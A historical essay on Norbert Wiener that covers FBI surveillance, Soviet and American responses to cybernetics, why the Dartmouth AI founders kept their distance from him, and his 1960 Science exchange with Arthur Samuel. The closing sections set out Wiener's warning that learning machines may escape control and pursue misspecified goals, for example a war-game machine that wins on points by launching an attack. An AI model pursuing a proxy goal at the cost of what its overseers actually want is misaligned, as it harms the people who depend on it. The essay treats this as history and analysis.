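Most of what is known about the surveillance comes from Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman, the biographers who investigated Wiener's break with McCulloch. They worked partly from newly declassified documents. According to a Book News annotation of their biography, the documents show how the CIA and FBI "sought to quash" Wiener's social activism.

Later writers give two reasons for the government's interest in Wiener. Slava Gerovitch, a historian of Soviet science at MIT, writes in Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) that Wiener's pacifism after Hiroshima brought him under "close FBI watch". Cornelia Dean's New York Times review of the biography, excerpted in the Cybernetics Society's *Recent Reviews of "Dark Hero of the Information Age"*, attributes it to his interest in Soviet cybernetics. These reasons suggest different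 starting dates, because Wiener announced his refusal of military work in January 1947, but Soviet scientists could not openly defend cybernetics until 1955. The FBI may have worried first about his pacifism and later about his interest in Soviet cybernetics as well.

Gerovitch does not say when the surveillance began, nor does he quote or describe what agents wrote in the file. He thanks Conway and Siegelman for sharing their archival findings, so his article does not independently confirm their account.

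In April 2018 the journalist JPat Brown asked the FBI for "preprocessed files" on Wiener, meaning files it had already prepared for release. His request, *Dr. Norbert Wiener (FBI)*, ended with the result "No Responsive Documents". Because the request covered only preprocessed files, the result does not show that the FBI never had a file on Wiener, or that it no longer has one.

Having a file was not unusual for a politically active scientist. Einstein's runs to a thousand pages, according to Technology and Society's *Book Review* of a collection of such files. The FBI also compiled a stack of folders on the Federation of American Scientists, whose position on the arms race was close to Wiener's. In the Federation's *The Early FAS and the FBI*, a staff member reports finding plenty of wild accusations in the folders, but not from the FBI. Informers had reported on meetings, and the Navy had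 sent one of its own scientists, who was reluctant, to join a local chapter. Willard Libby of the Atomic Energy Commission asked whether the Attorney General had considered putting the Federation on his list of subversive organizations. In a draft reply, the FBI said its investigation had not shown the group to be dominated by Communists.

### Whether it did Wiener any harm

Wiener's career shows little sign of damage from the surveillance. He kept his chair at MIT, published books and articles throughout the 1950s, and appeared in an NBC documentary in 1954. He traveled to Mexico, France, India and the Soviet Union, and he received the National Medal of Science shortly before he died.

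He also had less to lose than many of his colleagues. The Federation's article explains that officials could use security clearances to cast suspicion on scientists who questioned government policy. Someone who worked on weapons could lose his job that way, as Oppenheimer lost his position as a government adviser in 1954. Wiener had given up weapons work in 1947 and did not need a clearance.

Self-censorship is harder to rule out. Triclot notes that Wiener wrote many articles against the hydrogen bomb and the arms race until the Korean War began in June 1950. If he then became more careful, the political climate could have silenced him without anyone threatening him. But his comparison of the FBI with the Soviet secret police appeared two months into the war, and a frightened author would probably have asked the publisher to remove it.

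### The case of Dirk Struik

Dirk Struik, a Marxist mathematician at MIT and a friend of Wiener's, had a much worse time. According to Time's *The Struik Case*, an informer named Herbert Philbrick testified that Struik had lectured at secret meetings of Communist cells in Cambridge. Struik told journalists that he did not belong to the party and tried to be "a Marxist in the broadest sense", but he refused to answer when the House Un-American Activities Committee asked whether he was a member.

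In September 1951 a Massachusetts grand jury indicted Struik for conspiring to overthrow the state and federal governments. MIT suspended him from teaching but kept paying his full salary and benefits, according to MIT News. The case never came to trial, and in May 1956 a judge dismissed the indictment because the Supreme Court had ruled that federal law took precedence over the state's subversion law, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Struik's Suspension Terminated by MIT*.

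MIT took Struik back but censured him for a "comparative lack of candor", and in January 1957 The Harvard Crimson covered another report on him, this one by a state commission. Many years later, Struik said he was angry with the state and not with MIT, whose conduct he found "not appropriate, but understandable".

He made the remark to MIT News, and added that he had fought back.

Wiener and Struik worked at the same institute in the same years but fared very differently. Prosecutors pursued Struik over alleged ties to the Communist Party, while nobody seems to have accused Wiener of any. Struik summed up Wiener's view of capitalism and communism as "plague on both your houses". Wiener's criticism of the government may have led the FBI to watch him, but there is no sign that anyone took action against him for it.

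### The Soviet press attacks cybernetics

The Soviet campaign against cybernetics began with a cover of the American magazine Time that pictured a Harvard computer in naval uniform. *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Gerovitch, Nautilus, 2015) describes how Boris Agapov, the science editor of the Literary Gazette, came across the picture. In May 1950 he published an article mocking American capitalists who dreamed of replacing workers and soldiers with obedient robots. Agapov had not read *Cybernetics* and knew of it only from Time. *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (Peters, 2012) quotes his description of Wiener as a man unknown except for being old, "very fleshy", and a smoker of cigars.

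Other writers took the article as a signal from above. Libraries withdrew *Cybernetics* from general circulation, and apparently only secret military libraries kept copies. The psychologist Mikhail Iaroshevskii, who had not read the book either, borrowed most of his arguments from Agapov. He seized on Wiener's remark that the computer revolution was "bound to devalue the human brain". Wiener had meant it as a warning about what would happen to workers in a society that valued only buying and selling, but Iaroshevskii treated it as something Wiener wanted, and wrote that "semanticists-cannibals" concluded from it that most of humanity had to be exterminated.

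The attacks went on for several years. In 1953 an author who signed himself "Materialist" asked in the country's leading philosophy journal whom cybernetics served. The 1954 edition of a standard philosophical dictionary called it a "reactionary pseudoscience" that aimed to turn workers into extensions of the machine. The critics contradicted one another, describing cybernetics as both worthless and a dangerous weapon. They also ignored Wiener's refusal to do military work, or had never heard of it.

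Peters doubts that the Soviet critics cared much about cybernetics. He finds no direct evidence that Stalin took part, and he considers the campaign more anti-American than anti-cybernetic. Soviet critics treated genetics, relativity and quantum mechanics in much the same way. The dictionary's complaint about Wiener was close to his own complaint that industry used people as parts of a machine, though the critics had not read him.

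### Rehabilitation through the military

While journalists ridiculed thinking machines, the Soviet military was building computers. In January 1950 two government bodies began competing to produce a large electronic machine for military calculations. The winning machine, Strela, went into service in seven copies and was used to help design the hydrogen bomb. Engineers had to choose their terms carefully, so they wrote "storage" instead of "memory" and called information theory "the statistical theory of electrical signal transmission with noise".

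One of these military specialists, Anatolii Kitov, got hold of *Cybernetics* in 1952 and decided it was serious science. *Betrothal and Betrayal* (Peters, 2008) describes how he and the mathematician Aleksei Liapunov spent the next three years testing a defense of it at seminars and conferences. Stalin died in March 1953, and in summer 1955 the philosophy journal that had printed Materialist's attack published their article, "The Main Features of Cybernetics", which Sergei Sobolev, the chief mathematician of the nuclear weapons program, also signed. A second article, by the philosopher Ernest Kolman, defended cybernetics on ideological grounds.

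Sobolev, Kitov and Liapunov argued that cybernetics worked and so had to be ideologically correct, rather than trying to reconcile it with Marxist philosophy. In *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War*, Gerovitch describes this as one of two strategies open to Soviet scientists, who could either translate a theory into political language or separate its supposedly neutral content from ideology altogether. The second strategy protected cybernetics but left little room for Wiener's social criticism, which was not neutral and applied to Soviet ministries as well as American corporations.

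Scientists soon used the new name to protect other subjects too. Geneticists, whose field Stalin had suppressed, began to call their work "biological cybernetics", and mathematical economists called theirs "economic cybernetics". Gerovitch argues in his history *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* that Soviet cybernetics became a social movement for radical reform in science and society. Its followers saw the computer as a source of objective truth that party officials could not distort. Wiener had more doubts about giving machines that kind of authority.

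### Moscow and India

Wiener visited the Soviet Union in June 1960. His father had emigrated from Białystok, then in the Russian Empire, and Peters compares Wiener's reception to that of a prophet returning home. According to Freeman Dyson in The New York Review of Books, Soviet officials praised Wiener lavishly, but he felt less at home there than in India. He told his hosts that science had to be free from the restraints of political ideology. He thought Marxist ideology was as destructive of human values as that of free-market capitalism.

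The government ignored the plea and kept supporting cybernetics. In October 1961 the Academy of Sciences' Cybernetics Council published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, just in time for a party congress. The new Party Program named cybernetics among the sciences that would help build communism, and newspapers began calling computers "machines of communism". The most ambitious proposal was for a national computer network that would collect economic data and manage the entire economy as one feedback system.

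This was close to the governing machine that Père Dubarle had imagined in 1948 and that Wiener had discussed in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. The network was never built, mainly because officials saw it as a threat to their power. The institute planning it, founded in 1963, did not get its first computer until 1967 and had to install the machine in a local high school. In the 1970s each ministry built its own system, incompatible with the others. Gerovitch writes in Nautilus that these systems piled up raw data and produced enormous amounts of paperwork, while distorted reports from lower-level officials paralyzed decision-making.

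India also honored Wiener. He visited several times, and Prime Minister Nehru and other leaders received him personally. He gave lectures and advised the government to found technical institutes and encourage home-grown technical industries. He hoped that automation would let poor countries industrialize without the horrors Europe had gone through in the nineteenth century. Dyson believes this advice was contributing fifty years later to India's information technology industry, though he does not trace any particular institute or company to it.

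Wiener was useful to his hosts in both countries because they wanted to industrialize quickly and he was the most famous living authority on automatic machines. Their welcome is good evidence of his reputation abroad, but much weaker evidence that anyone there took his warnings seriously.

### Alarm in Washington

American officials took the Soviet announcements seriously. The CIA set up a branch under the analyst John J. Ford to study Soviet cybernetics. In August 1961 the agency's researchers reported that the Soviets were ready to apply cybernetic control to "the shaping of society as a whole". At the home of the Secretary of Defense on 15 October 1962, Ford briefed Robert Kennedy and other senior officials on the threat until news arrived that the Soviets had placed missiles in Cuba.

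Their interest continued through the missile crisis. On 20 October Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, warned Robert Kennedy that by 1970 the Soviets might have whole industries run by "self-teaching computers". If America went on neglecting cybernetics, he concluded, "we are finished". The following month the president asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to look into it. Wiesner had worked with Wiener on the hearing device and had protected McCulloch's group after the quarrel.

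Wiesner thought the idea of a "cybernetics gap" was ridiculous, and the experts on his panel, chaired by Walter Rosenblith of MIT, agreed. Kenneth Arrow, the panel's leading economist, thought Soviet planners were collecting enormous amounts of data without knowing how to use it. Herbert Simon, whose economic work Wiener had dismissed in 1954, also took part and later called the CIA's document "a fairy story". He joked that the panel had been too honest, since a frightening report would have paid for American research in artificial intelligence for years. Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964 and could find only one modern automated factory, a champagne bottling plant.

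Some American observers were less dismissive. Edward Feigenbaum, a young computer scientist, attended an international congress on automatic control that opened in Moscow on 27 June 1960. He reported that Soviet computer research was only slightly behind the West's and would advance quickly if researchers got better access to computers. A 1964 CIA report covered Soviet work on machine learning, pattern recognition and models of the brain, all of which the Soviets classed as cybernetics. *Cybernetics and its development in the Soviet Union* (Levien and Maron, 1964) surveyed the field for RAND, with intended readers who included government officials and the military.

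The American Society for Cybernetics also came out of this alarm. David Auerbach writes in Issues in Science and Technology that the CIA created it in 1964, and notes the irony, since Wiener refused military money. Umpleby (2008), a former president of the society, writes in *A Brief History of Cybernetics in the United States* that its founders were a Washington luncheon club whose members included Ford and people from the Atomic Energy Commission, IBM and Univac. He agrees that the society owed its existence more to the Cold War than to the Macy conferences. But Ford was one of at least six members, so "created" probably overstates the CIA's part.

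### Suspicion and neglect

In Baltic Worlds, Gerovitch argues that the FBI's surveillance of Wiener cast suspicion on his ideas, and that the scare of the early 1960s then made cybernetics look communist and made it harder to fund. He quotes Heinz von Foerster, an editor of the Macy proceedings, who recalled that officials wanted to "chase out cybernetics as fast as they could". Von Foerster added that they neglected it but did not suppress it.

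The timing does not fit this explanation well. Soviet newspapers attacked Wiener until 1954, which should have helped him with anti-communists at home. By the time Washington became alarmed, in 1961, many American scientists already regarded cybernetics as a fad. Funding did not stop at once either. The National Science Foundation gave the new society a grant to help start its journal. Von Foerster's own laboratory at the University of Illinois, founded in 1958, was the leading American center for cybernetics through the 1960s. It lost its government funds in the early 1970s, when Congress cut off money for research that had no military purpose.

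The file could not have had much direct influence on other scientists either, because they did not know what was in it. They did know Wiener's public opinions, and some may have held those against him, as could officials who had seen FBI reports. But Gerovitch does not name any American who disregarded Wiener's warnings about machines because the FBI distrusted him or because Moscow admired him.

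There is better evidence that Soviet interest drew attention to cybernetics but not to Wiener's warnings. Schlesinger worried that computers that taught themselves and ran whole industries would work well for the Soviets. Wiener, who had written about such machines since 1949, feared that they might defy their owners. An Air Force commander warned that Moscow might impose an "authoritarian, centralized, cybernated" system on the United States. Wiener had also worried about governments using machines to control people, but he thought the American government was capable of it too.

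Arrow came closer to Wiener's warning about leaders who hand their decisions to a machine. He suspected that computers in government might serve only as "a mystical symbol of accuracy". But he was arguing that the Soviet program posed little threat, and once the panel had accepted that, it had no obvious reason to ask what such machines might do if Americans used them.

In November 1964, eight months after Wiener's death, Georgetown University held a conference on the social impact of cybernetics. Ford gave a paper there on the Soviet program and predicted "a new kind of international competition" over the use of information in government.

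## Why the founders of artificial intelligence kept their distance

In the summer of 1955, four Americans who wanted to build thinking machines named their subject artificial intelligence rather than cybernetics. One of them, John McCarthy, later wrote that he had picked the name partly to avoid having to deal with Wiener. Wiener did not attend the meeting the four organized at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire the following year, from which historians usually date the field.

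### The proposal and the guest list

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) asked for support for a two-month study by ten people. McCarthy was then an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth, and Marvin Minsky was a junior fellow at Harvard. Their co-authors were Nathaniel Rochester, who managed information research at IBM, and Claude Shannon. The proposal was based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it.

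The proposal listed seven topics, including language, networks of artificial nerve cells, machines that improve themselves, and the role of randomness in creative thinking. It credited Pitts and McCulloch, among others, with work on nerve networks. Neither the topics nor the authors' short biographies mentioned Wiener or cybernetics.

The guest list is better evidence than the proposal, because a short proposal can leave out a famous name for many reasons. Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* reconstructs the list from the Rockefeller Foundation's file and from notes that her husband Ray and other participants kept. In June 1955 McCarthy and Shannon discussed possible participants with Robert Morison, the Foundation's director of biological and medical research. The names included von Neumann, Ross Ashby, the psychologist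 Donald Hebb and Oliver Selfridge, who had worked with Wiener. Donald MacKay, a British information theorist, was another possibility. By May 1956 McCarthy had a list of eleven people, and he expected Julian Bigelow, Wiener's wartime partner, to stay for the whole summer. MacKay did not come, but Ashby and McCulloch made short visits.

The organizers clearly had no rule against cyberneticians. Trenchard More, who attended for three weeks in Rochester's place, included Wiener on a list of thirty-two people. He ranked them roughly by attendance, interest, importance to the project or "suggested attendance", and put Wiener thirtieth, just after Pitts. Ray Solomonoff's list of the people who came includes neither man. Someone may therefore have suggested Wiener, but there is no sign that the organizers invited him, that he declined, or that they discussed and rejected him.

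*Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Kline, 2011) draws on unpublished archives to study the conference's origins, and describes the relationships between the three subjects in the 1950s as complex. The guest list fits that description better than one of complete separation.

### What McCarthy remembered

McCarthy explained the name "artificial intelligence" several times, always decades later. He wrote his notes *The Dartmouth Conference* (April 1987) from memory, without consulting documents or interviewing anyone. He and Shannon had been collecting papers for a book, which they called *Automata Studies* because Shannon wanted a modest title that did not suggest machine intelligence. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, so when he had to name the summer project he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast". He did not mention Wiener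 in this explanation or among the scientists he remembered having in mind for the meeting.

The more famous explanation comes from *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield*, a draft dated July 1988, almost thirty-three years after the proposal. In it, McCarthy (1988) wrote that he had coined the name partly so that people would not connect his work with cybernetics. Cyberneticians focused on analog feedback, which works with continuously varying quantities, and this "seemed misguided" to him. He also wanted to avoid having to either accept Wiener "as a guru" or argue with him.

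The two explanations are compatible. McCarthy wanted a bold name because Shannon had been cautious, and he avoided the existing one, "cybernetics", because of his opinion of Wiener. In a third account, the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he said only that he had to call the meeting something. He also admitted that he had no right to complain about *Automata Studies*, since it contained a famous paper by the logician Stephen Kleene.

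In 1987 McCarthy wrongly remembered Selfridge as having signed the proposal. He also believed that the organizers had asked for $15,000, but the Rockefeller Archive Center gives the figure as $13,500.

McCarthy made the 1988 statement in a review of a book of essays about artificial intelligence, mostly by sociologists and philosophers. One contributor had listed earlier scientists, including Wiener, who had supposedly influenced the field's pioneers. McCarthy replied that many of them had influenced him only negatively. He was annoyed with the essay and had a reason to stress his independence. He also told historians who wanted to know what the organizers had been thinking to get a copy of the proposal, which mentions no disagreement with cybernetics.

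But McCarthy had expressed a similar opinion of Wiener in his 1980 review of Heims's double biography, when nobody was accusing McCarthy of borrowing from Wiener. He called Wiener "inclined to pontificate" and said that Wiener thought some of his own contributions more important than many others did, though he considered Wiener's mathematics outstanding. The personal reason McCarthy gave in 1988 is therefore probably genuine, but he called it only one of several, and nothing from 1955 shows how much it mattered then.

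The 1988 draft also contains the sentence "Some of us carefully avoided the name 'cybernetics'", which suggests that McCarthy was not alone. He removed it from the later version of the review, where he speaks only for himself. Later writers have sometimes gone further than he did, as when Mishra writes in a blog post about the name that McCarthy feared Wiener might dominate a conference on cybernetics. That is a guess about what McCarthy meant, since his statement concerns only the name of the field.

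### One equation, two methods

To judge McCarthy's technical objection, suppose a machine has to find the number x for which 2x + 3 = 11.

To solve 2x + 3 = 11, a feedback device starts with a guess for x, measures how far the left side is from 11, and changes the guess by some fraction k of that error. If k is ¼ and the first guess is 0, the left side is 3 and the error is 8, so the next guess is 2. The guesses that follow are 3, 3.5 and 3.75, approaching 4. Each correction multiplies the error by 1 − 2k, which is ½ here. If k is 1, the multiplier is −1, and the guesses alternate between 0 and 8 forever. If k is larger, the swings grow, which is the hunting that Wiener described in badly designed steering engines.

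Symbolic AI programs digital computers to manipulate symbols by rules. A symbolic program solves an equation by applying these rules rather than by guessing. One rule removes an added number by subtracting it from both sides, and another removes a multiplier by dividing both sides by it, so 2x = 8 becomes x = 4. The answer is exact, and the same two rules turn ax + b = c into x = (c − b)/a without any numbers.

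Feedback has an advantage when nobody can write down an equation for the system being controlled. A thermostat needs no formula for how a room loses heat. Feedback is much less useful for proving a theorem, because there is no obvious way to measure how far a half-finished proof is from a complete one, and so no error to reduce.

Over Christmas 1955, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon worked out on paper the operation of the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic. As Communications of the ACM's *Conjoined Twins* explains, the program treated reasoning as a tree whose branches were sequences of possible steps. The tree quickly became too large to search completely, so the program used heuristics, rules of thumb that cut off unpromising branches.

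McCarthy thought Wiener had missed the importance of heuristics and pattern matching. In 1980 he wrote that significant problems in biology and sociology needed more than "the ideas of feedback and filtering". This is an objection to Wiener's ideas, and there is evidence that McCarthy already held something like it at Dartmouth. He and his colleagues had written in the proposal that the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of existing machines, not the size of those machines.

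Ashby's talk on 23 July 1956 brought out the disagreement. He described his homeostat, an electrical machine with four connected units, each with a magnetic needle that stayed near the center while the system was stable. If a needle swung far enough to hit a stop, the machine changed some of its own connections, repeating this until it found a stable arrangement. According to the notes that Grace Solomonoff quotes, the machine did not retain old solutions, so after learning to handle situation A and then situation B, it took just as long to handle A again. The time it needed also grew exponentially with the number of units. McCarthy thought the only real problem was how to speed up the search. Ashby agreed, but Ray Solomonoff noted that Ashby had fewer ideas for solving it.

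McCarthy's criticism was sound when applied to the homeostat, but it described Wiener's work incompletely. Wiener had argued for digital computers in 1940, and his chess program of 1948 was a search guided by rules, which has little to do with analog feedback. McCarthy was right, however, that Wiener had not made programming the center of his theory.

The founders of artificial intelligence did not all favor symbols in 1955, either. Rochester simulated nerve networks on IBM computers, and Minsky had built a machine that imitated learning in such networks. According to Communications of the ACM, the sharper division came in the 1960s, when leaders of the field drew firm boundaries to exclude approaches inherited from cybernetics. Newell later recalled that researchers who worked with continuous systems ended up in electrical engineering departments and the artificial intelligence researchers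 in computer science. A study of citations found that work on neural networks was more prominent than symbolic work through the 1950s and into the early 1960s, but researchers cited it much less over the next two decades. Neural networks have since become the dominant method in artificial intelligence, so McCarthy was too quick to dismiss some of the ideas around cybernetics. He was right about programming, though, because these networks run as programs on digital computers.

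### Why method does not explain the guest list

In his 1988 review of the essays on artificial intelligence, McCarthy named five people who had not seen machine intelligence as a matter of programming computers: von Neumann, Wiener, McCulloch, Ashby and MacKay. The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop had great hopes of a contribution from von Neumann, but he was already too ill to come. They expected MacKay for the whole summer, and Ashby and McCulloch both took part. Wiener seems to be the only one of the five they did not ask, although he worked in a neighboring state and MacKay and Ashby lived in Britain.

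The disagreement about method therefore explains the new name better than it explains Wiener's absence. His personal standing is a more likely reason, especially given McCarthy's remark about a guru. But the organizers may also have preferred to invite people they knew. McCarthy had met von Neumann while at Princeton, and von Neumann had encouraged him to write up an idea about representing the brain and its surroundings as simple abstract machines. There is no sign of a similar tie to Wiener. The organizers also had very little money, and may have assumed that someone so famous would be too busy for a small summer project.

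### Minsky, Shannon, Simon and Selfridge

Minsky had personal contact with Wiener but did not follow him. In the 1988 draft, McCarthy wrote that someone would have to ask Minsky, Newell and Simon who had influenced them. By the later version, *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky had answered that neither Wiener nor von Neumann had influenced him, because he did not agree with their ideas. He did mention McCulloch, Pitts and the mathematical biologist Nicolas Rashevsky.

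This report is secondhand, but it is consistent with Minsky's long friendship with McCulloch, which shows that Minsky did not avoid everyone connected with cybernetics. He also had his own reasons for moving from nerve networks to symbols. In a tribute to Ray Solomonoff, he wrote that none of his own theories about learning in neural networks had seemed likely to lead to high-level ideas, and that Solomonoff's symbolic scheme for prediction "completely replaced" them. Grace Solomonoff's history is mainly about her husband, so it may overstate his part in this change, but the reason Minsky gave was about method, not Wiener.

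Shannon showed no wish to distance himself from Wiener. He had asked Fortune to give Wiener credit in 1953, and he objected to a bold title for *Automata Studies* because it might seem arrogant. He did not push his own theory on the new field either. McCarthy checked Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess and found that it never used "information" in the technical sense Shannon had introduced two years earlier. Shannon apparently thought a theory of communication and a program for choosing chess moves were separate problems.

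In Simon's case, the rejection came from Wiener, who had dismissed his economic work in the letter of 1954. David Auerbach, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, remarks that Simon did not ignore cybernetics and that the neglect was on Wiener's side. Nothing shows that Simon held the letter against Wiener, and he was changing subjects anyway when it was sent, at about the time he and Newell began the research that led to the Logic Theorist. His interest in computers had begun with *Giant Brains*, a popular book by Edmund Berkeley, and a small logic kit sold by mail as a "genuine brain machine". For some years Newell and Simon called their work "complex information processing" rather than use McCarthy's term, "artificial intelligence".

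Selfridge is the best evidence that a connection with Wiener did not disqualify anyone. Minsky strongly supported inviting him to Dartmouth, where Selfridge argued that deductive logic was "rather useless" for certain machines and that learning needed some statistics, a view Ray Solomonoff recorded as contrary to McCarthy's. Wiener had built his theory of prediction on statistics, so Selfridge, his former colleague, was defending something close to Wiener's approach. Selfridge was also a friend of Lettvin, with whom Wiener had broken in 1951, but there is no sign that the organizers took sides in that quarrel or even thought about it.

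### Money and leadership

The founders did not need to disown Wiener to get their first grant. The Rockefeller Foundation had supported his research with Rosenblueth, and Warren Weaver, who had corresponded with Wiener about machine translation, still worked there. Weaver was cautious about the Dartmouth proposal and left the decision to Morison. In November 1955 Morison offered $7,500 for five weeks, calling it "a modest gamble for exploring a new approach". He explained that his colleagues found mathematical models of thought hard to grasp. Morison doubted the whole subject, and a closer connection with Wiener might have reassured him or increased his doubts.

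Military money came later. McCarthy recalled that he and Minsky decided in the spring of 1958 that they wanted an artificial intelligence project at MIT, and met Jerome Wiesner in the hall. They asked for a room, a secretary, two programmers and a card-punching machine. Wiesner agreed at once. He also offered them six graduate students, because he had promised to support the students from a large contract with the armed services and had no work for them. The new group thus began in the Research Laboratory of Electronics, to which Wiener belonged. Around 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider began pressing for more computing research, and the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) gave him an office and a budget for it. McCarthy credited Licklider and ARPA's new money with much of the field's good fortune.

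Wiener refused to do weapons work, which would have made him an awkward partner for researchers with military sponsors. But McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" three years before the project at MIT and did not give funding as a reason. He thought the scientific establishment in general would have been a worse source of support than the military. He wrote that artificial intelligence would have grown much more slowly if its founders had needed to persuade committees of physicists, biologists and engineers.

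Leadership is a better explanation. In 1955 McCarthy was in his twenties and Wiener was sixty and famous. The public associated cybernetics with Wiener, so anyone who used that name for a new project would have had to agree with him or explain why not. A young scientist could reasonably want to avoid that without disliking him. McCarthy wrote that giving the subject a name was one of the meeting's main achievements, since it had produced few direct scientific results. Communications of the ACM describes artificial intelligence in its early years as a brand that helped researchers at a few elite institutions attract support and strengthen their position in computer science. Four of the first eleven winners of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, were Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon.

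### Did they know about the warnings?

By 1955, anyone interested in thinking machines would have found it hard to miss Wiener's warnings. *The Human Use of Human Beings* had been in print for five years, and Shannon and Wiener had appeared in the same television documentary in 1954. Ray Solomonoff wrote in a 1950 letter that cybernetics had been his main interest for four or five years. These men knew of Wiener, but that does not prove they had read his chapters on automation or on machines that learn.

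McCarthy knew some of Wiener's warnings by 1980. In his review of Heims, he wrote that Wiener had expected automatic factories to replace most manual labor before 1970, and had worried about unemployment but had "few concrete proposals". He suggested that the forecast failed because Wiener might not have seen how hard pattern matching and heuristics were. Both criticisms would apply to any author, so McCarthy was not discounting this warning because it came from Wiener. He had the benefit of hindsight, since 1970 had passed and most factories still needed workers. He did not discuss Wiener's other fear, that a machine might carry out its instructions in a way its owners never intended.

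The founders do not seem to have discussed that fear at Dartmouth either. The notes that Grace Solomonoff quotes from the meeting are about search, learning, games and proofs. The founders had written in their proposal that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, but they treated this as a research problem and did not ask whether people could keep control of such a machine. The omission is not very surprising in a request for a summer's funding.

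McCarthy's response to other people's warnings suggests that Wiener's personality was not the whole problem. The book he reviewed in 1988 quoted the critic Athanasiou, who called the culture of artificial intelligence "imperialist" and complained that its scientists were untroubled by "the old myths of tragic hubris". McCarthy called this bombast and said it was hard to get down to technical questions afterwards. In his 1987 notes he had similarly distinguished science fiction about robots, which needed ideas about the robots' effects, from serious ideas about how to build them. Most of Wiener's warnings were about effects, so McCarthy might have had little patience with them from any author.

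The new name and the guest list still meant that Wiener, one of the few scientists who had written seriously about losing control of learning machines, was absent when the people most likely to build them compared their plans. On 6 August 1956 Arthur Samuel led a discussion of his checkers program at Dartmouth, and Ray Solomonoff noted that Samuel was "entirely interested in the learning problem, not so much in checkers". Four years later Samuel answered Wiener's warning in *Science*.

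## The 1960 exchange with Arthur Samuel in Science

On 27 December 1959 Wiener lectured in Chicago to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association's journal, *Science*, published a version of the lecture on 6 May 1960 and a reply by Arthur Samuel on 16 September. Samuel worked for IBM and had written the checkers program that Wiener used as his main example, so few people were better placed to judge whether Wiener had understood the program.

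Samuel worked for IBM, which had an interest in how the public saw computers. His first checkers program ran on the IBM 701. According to the Centre for Computing History's *Arthur Lee Samuel*, IBM's president, Thomas J. Watson Sr., said before a demonstration that it would raise the price of IBM stock by 15 points, and it did. IBM's interest is a reason to check Samuel's argument carefully, but not to reject it.

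### Wiener's argument

Wiener (1960) began *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* with a belief he attributed to "the man in the street", that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. People took this to mean that they could always interfere with a machine and change what it was doing, so they dismissed Samuel Butler, the Victorian novelist who predicted that machines might take control of mankind. Wiener rejected the belief entirely. He wrote that the machines of Butler's time supplied only power, whereas modern ones also did some thinking and communicating.

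His main argument has four premises:

1. A learning machine can form strategies that its makers did not foresee.
2. It can act faster than people can understand what it is doing.
3. People may therefore have the power to stop it and still not know, until too late, that they should.
4. If its goal differs from what people really want, it can reach the goal at the cost of everything else they care about.

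If these premises are true, people have to get the goal right before they start a fast machine whose actions they cannot undo. Wiener wrote that the machine's purpose had better be the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". The argument does not require the machine to be more intelligent than a person or to want anything for itself.

### The checkers program

Wiener based the first premise on programs that played games. No machine can play checkers by working through every possible game, so a program looks a few moves ahead and scores each resulting position. The score is a weighted combination of factors such as the number of pieces and how freely they can move. If the weights are fixed, a trick that beats the program once will beat it again. A learning program reviews past games and looks for the weights that best separate wins from losses.

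Suppose a program counts an extra piece as 6 points and an extra available move as 1. Capturing a piece would leave it with three fewer available moves, for a score of 6 − 3 = 3. A quieter move would capture nothing but add two available moves, for a score of 2, so the program captures the piece. If past games lead it to change the weights to 4 and 2, the capture scores 4 − 6 = −2 and the quieter move scores 4, so the program makes the quieter move instead. Its programmer chose the factors and the method of adjusting the weights, but not the weights themselves or the new move.

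Samuel's results support this premise. In his 1959 paper, he reported that the program could learn to play better than he could in 8 or 10 hours of machine playing time. He had given it only the rules, "a sense of direction" and an incomplete list of factors, without specifying how much each factor mattered or even whether it helped or hurt the player. Wiener put the learning time at 10 to 20 hours, so if anything he understated how fast the program improved.

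Wiener concluded that such machines "escape from the completely effective control" of the people who make them. That is strong wording for a program that could beat its maker at checkers. Samuel could not predict every move, but he could stop the program at any time, and it could do nothing except play. Wiener needed his other premises to show that a machine that could surprise its maker was also dangerous.

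### The bottle factory

Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand everything a machine did, but he saw no reason to expect them to do so in much less time than the machine took to act. For example, a driver may hit a wall before he can react to what he sees. Wiener also argued that control requires information. He compared the lack of it to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which patients may have sound muscles but cannot stand because they do not sense the position of their limbs.

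Wiener's business example was a bottle factory run for maximum productivity. Unsalable bottles might bankrupt the owner before he learned he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Suppose the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day at 5 cents each, and the owner can sell only 60,000. The 40,000 left over cost him $2,000 a day. If he checks the warehouse after a week, he has lost $14,000, and after 180 days he has lost $360,000. The loss is the daily surplus times the cost of a bottle times the delay, so the same delay costs more when the machine is more productive. If output rises to 160,000 bottles a day, the loss after 180 days rises to $900,000. To keep it to $14,000, the owner would have to discover the mistake in less than three days.

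For this reason, Wiener wanted people's understanding of their machines to keep pace with the machines' performance. But the factory is a weak example of a machine working too fast, because any owner who read his monthly accounts would notice the problem well within six months. It better illustrates a wrong goal, since the owner asked for bottles when he wanted profit.

### The war game and the slave

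A nuclear war would allow much less time for correction. Wiener thought it quite possible that learning machines would help decide when to launch a nuclear attack. They could not learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. They would have to learn from war games, and someone would have to write the rules for winning.

Suppose those rules award 10 points for destroying an enemy base and subtract 1 for losing a city. Destroying five bases and losing twenty cities scores 50 − 20 = 30. A truce scores 0, so the machine attacks. Wiener warned that a machine could win "a nominal victory on points" in this way while sacrificing national survival.

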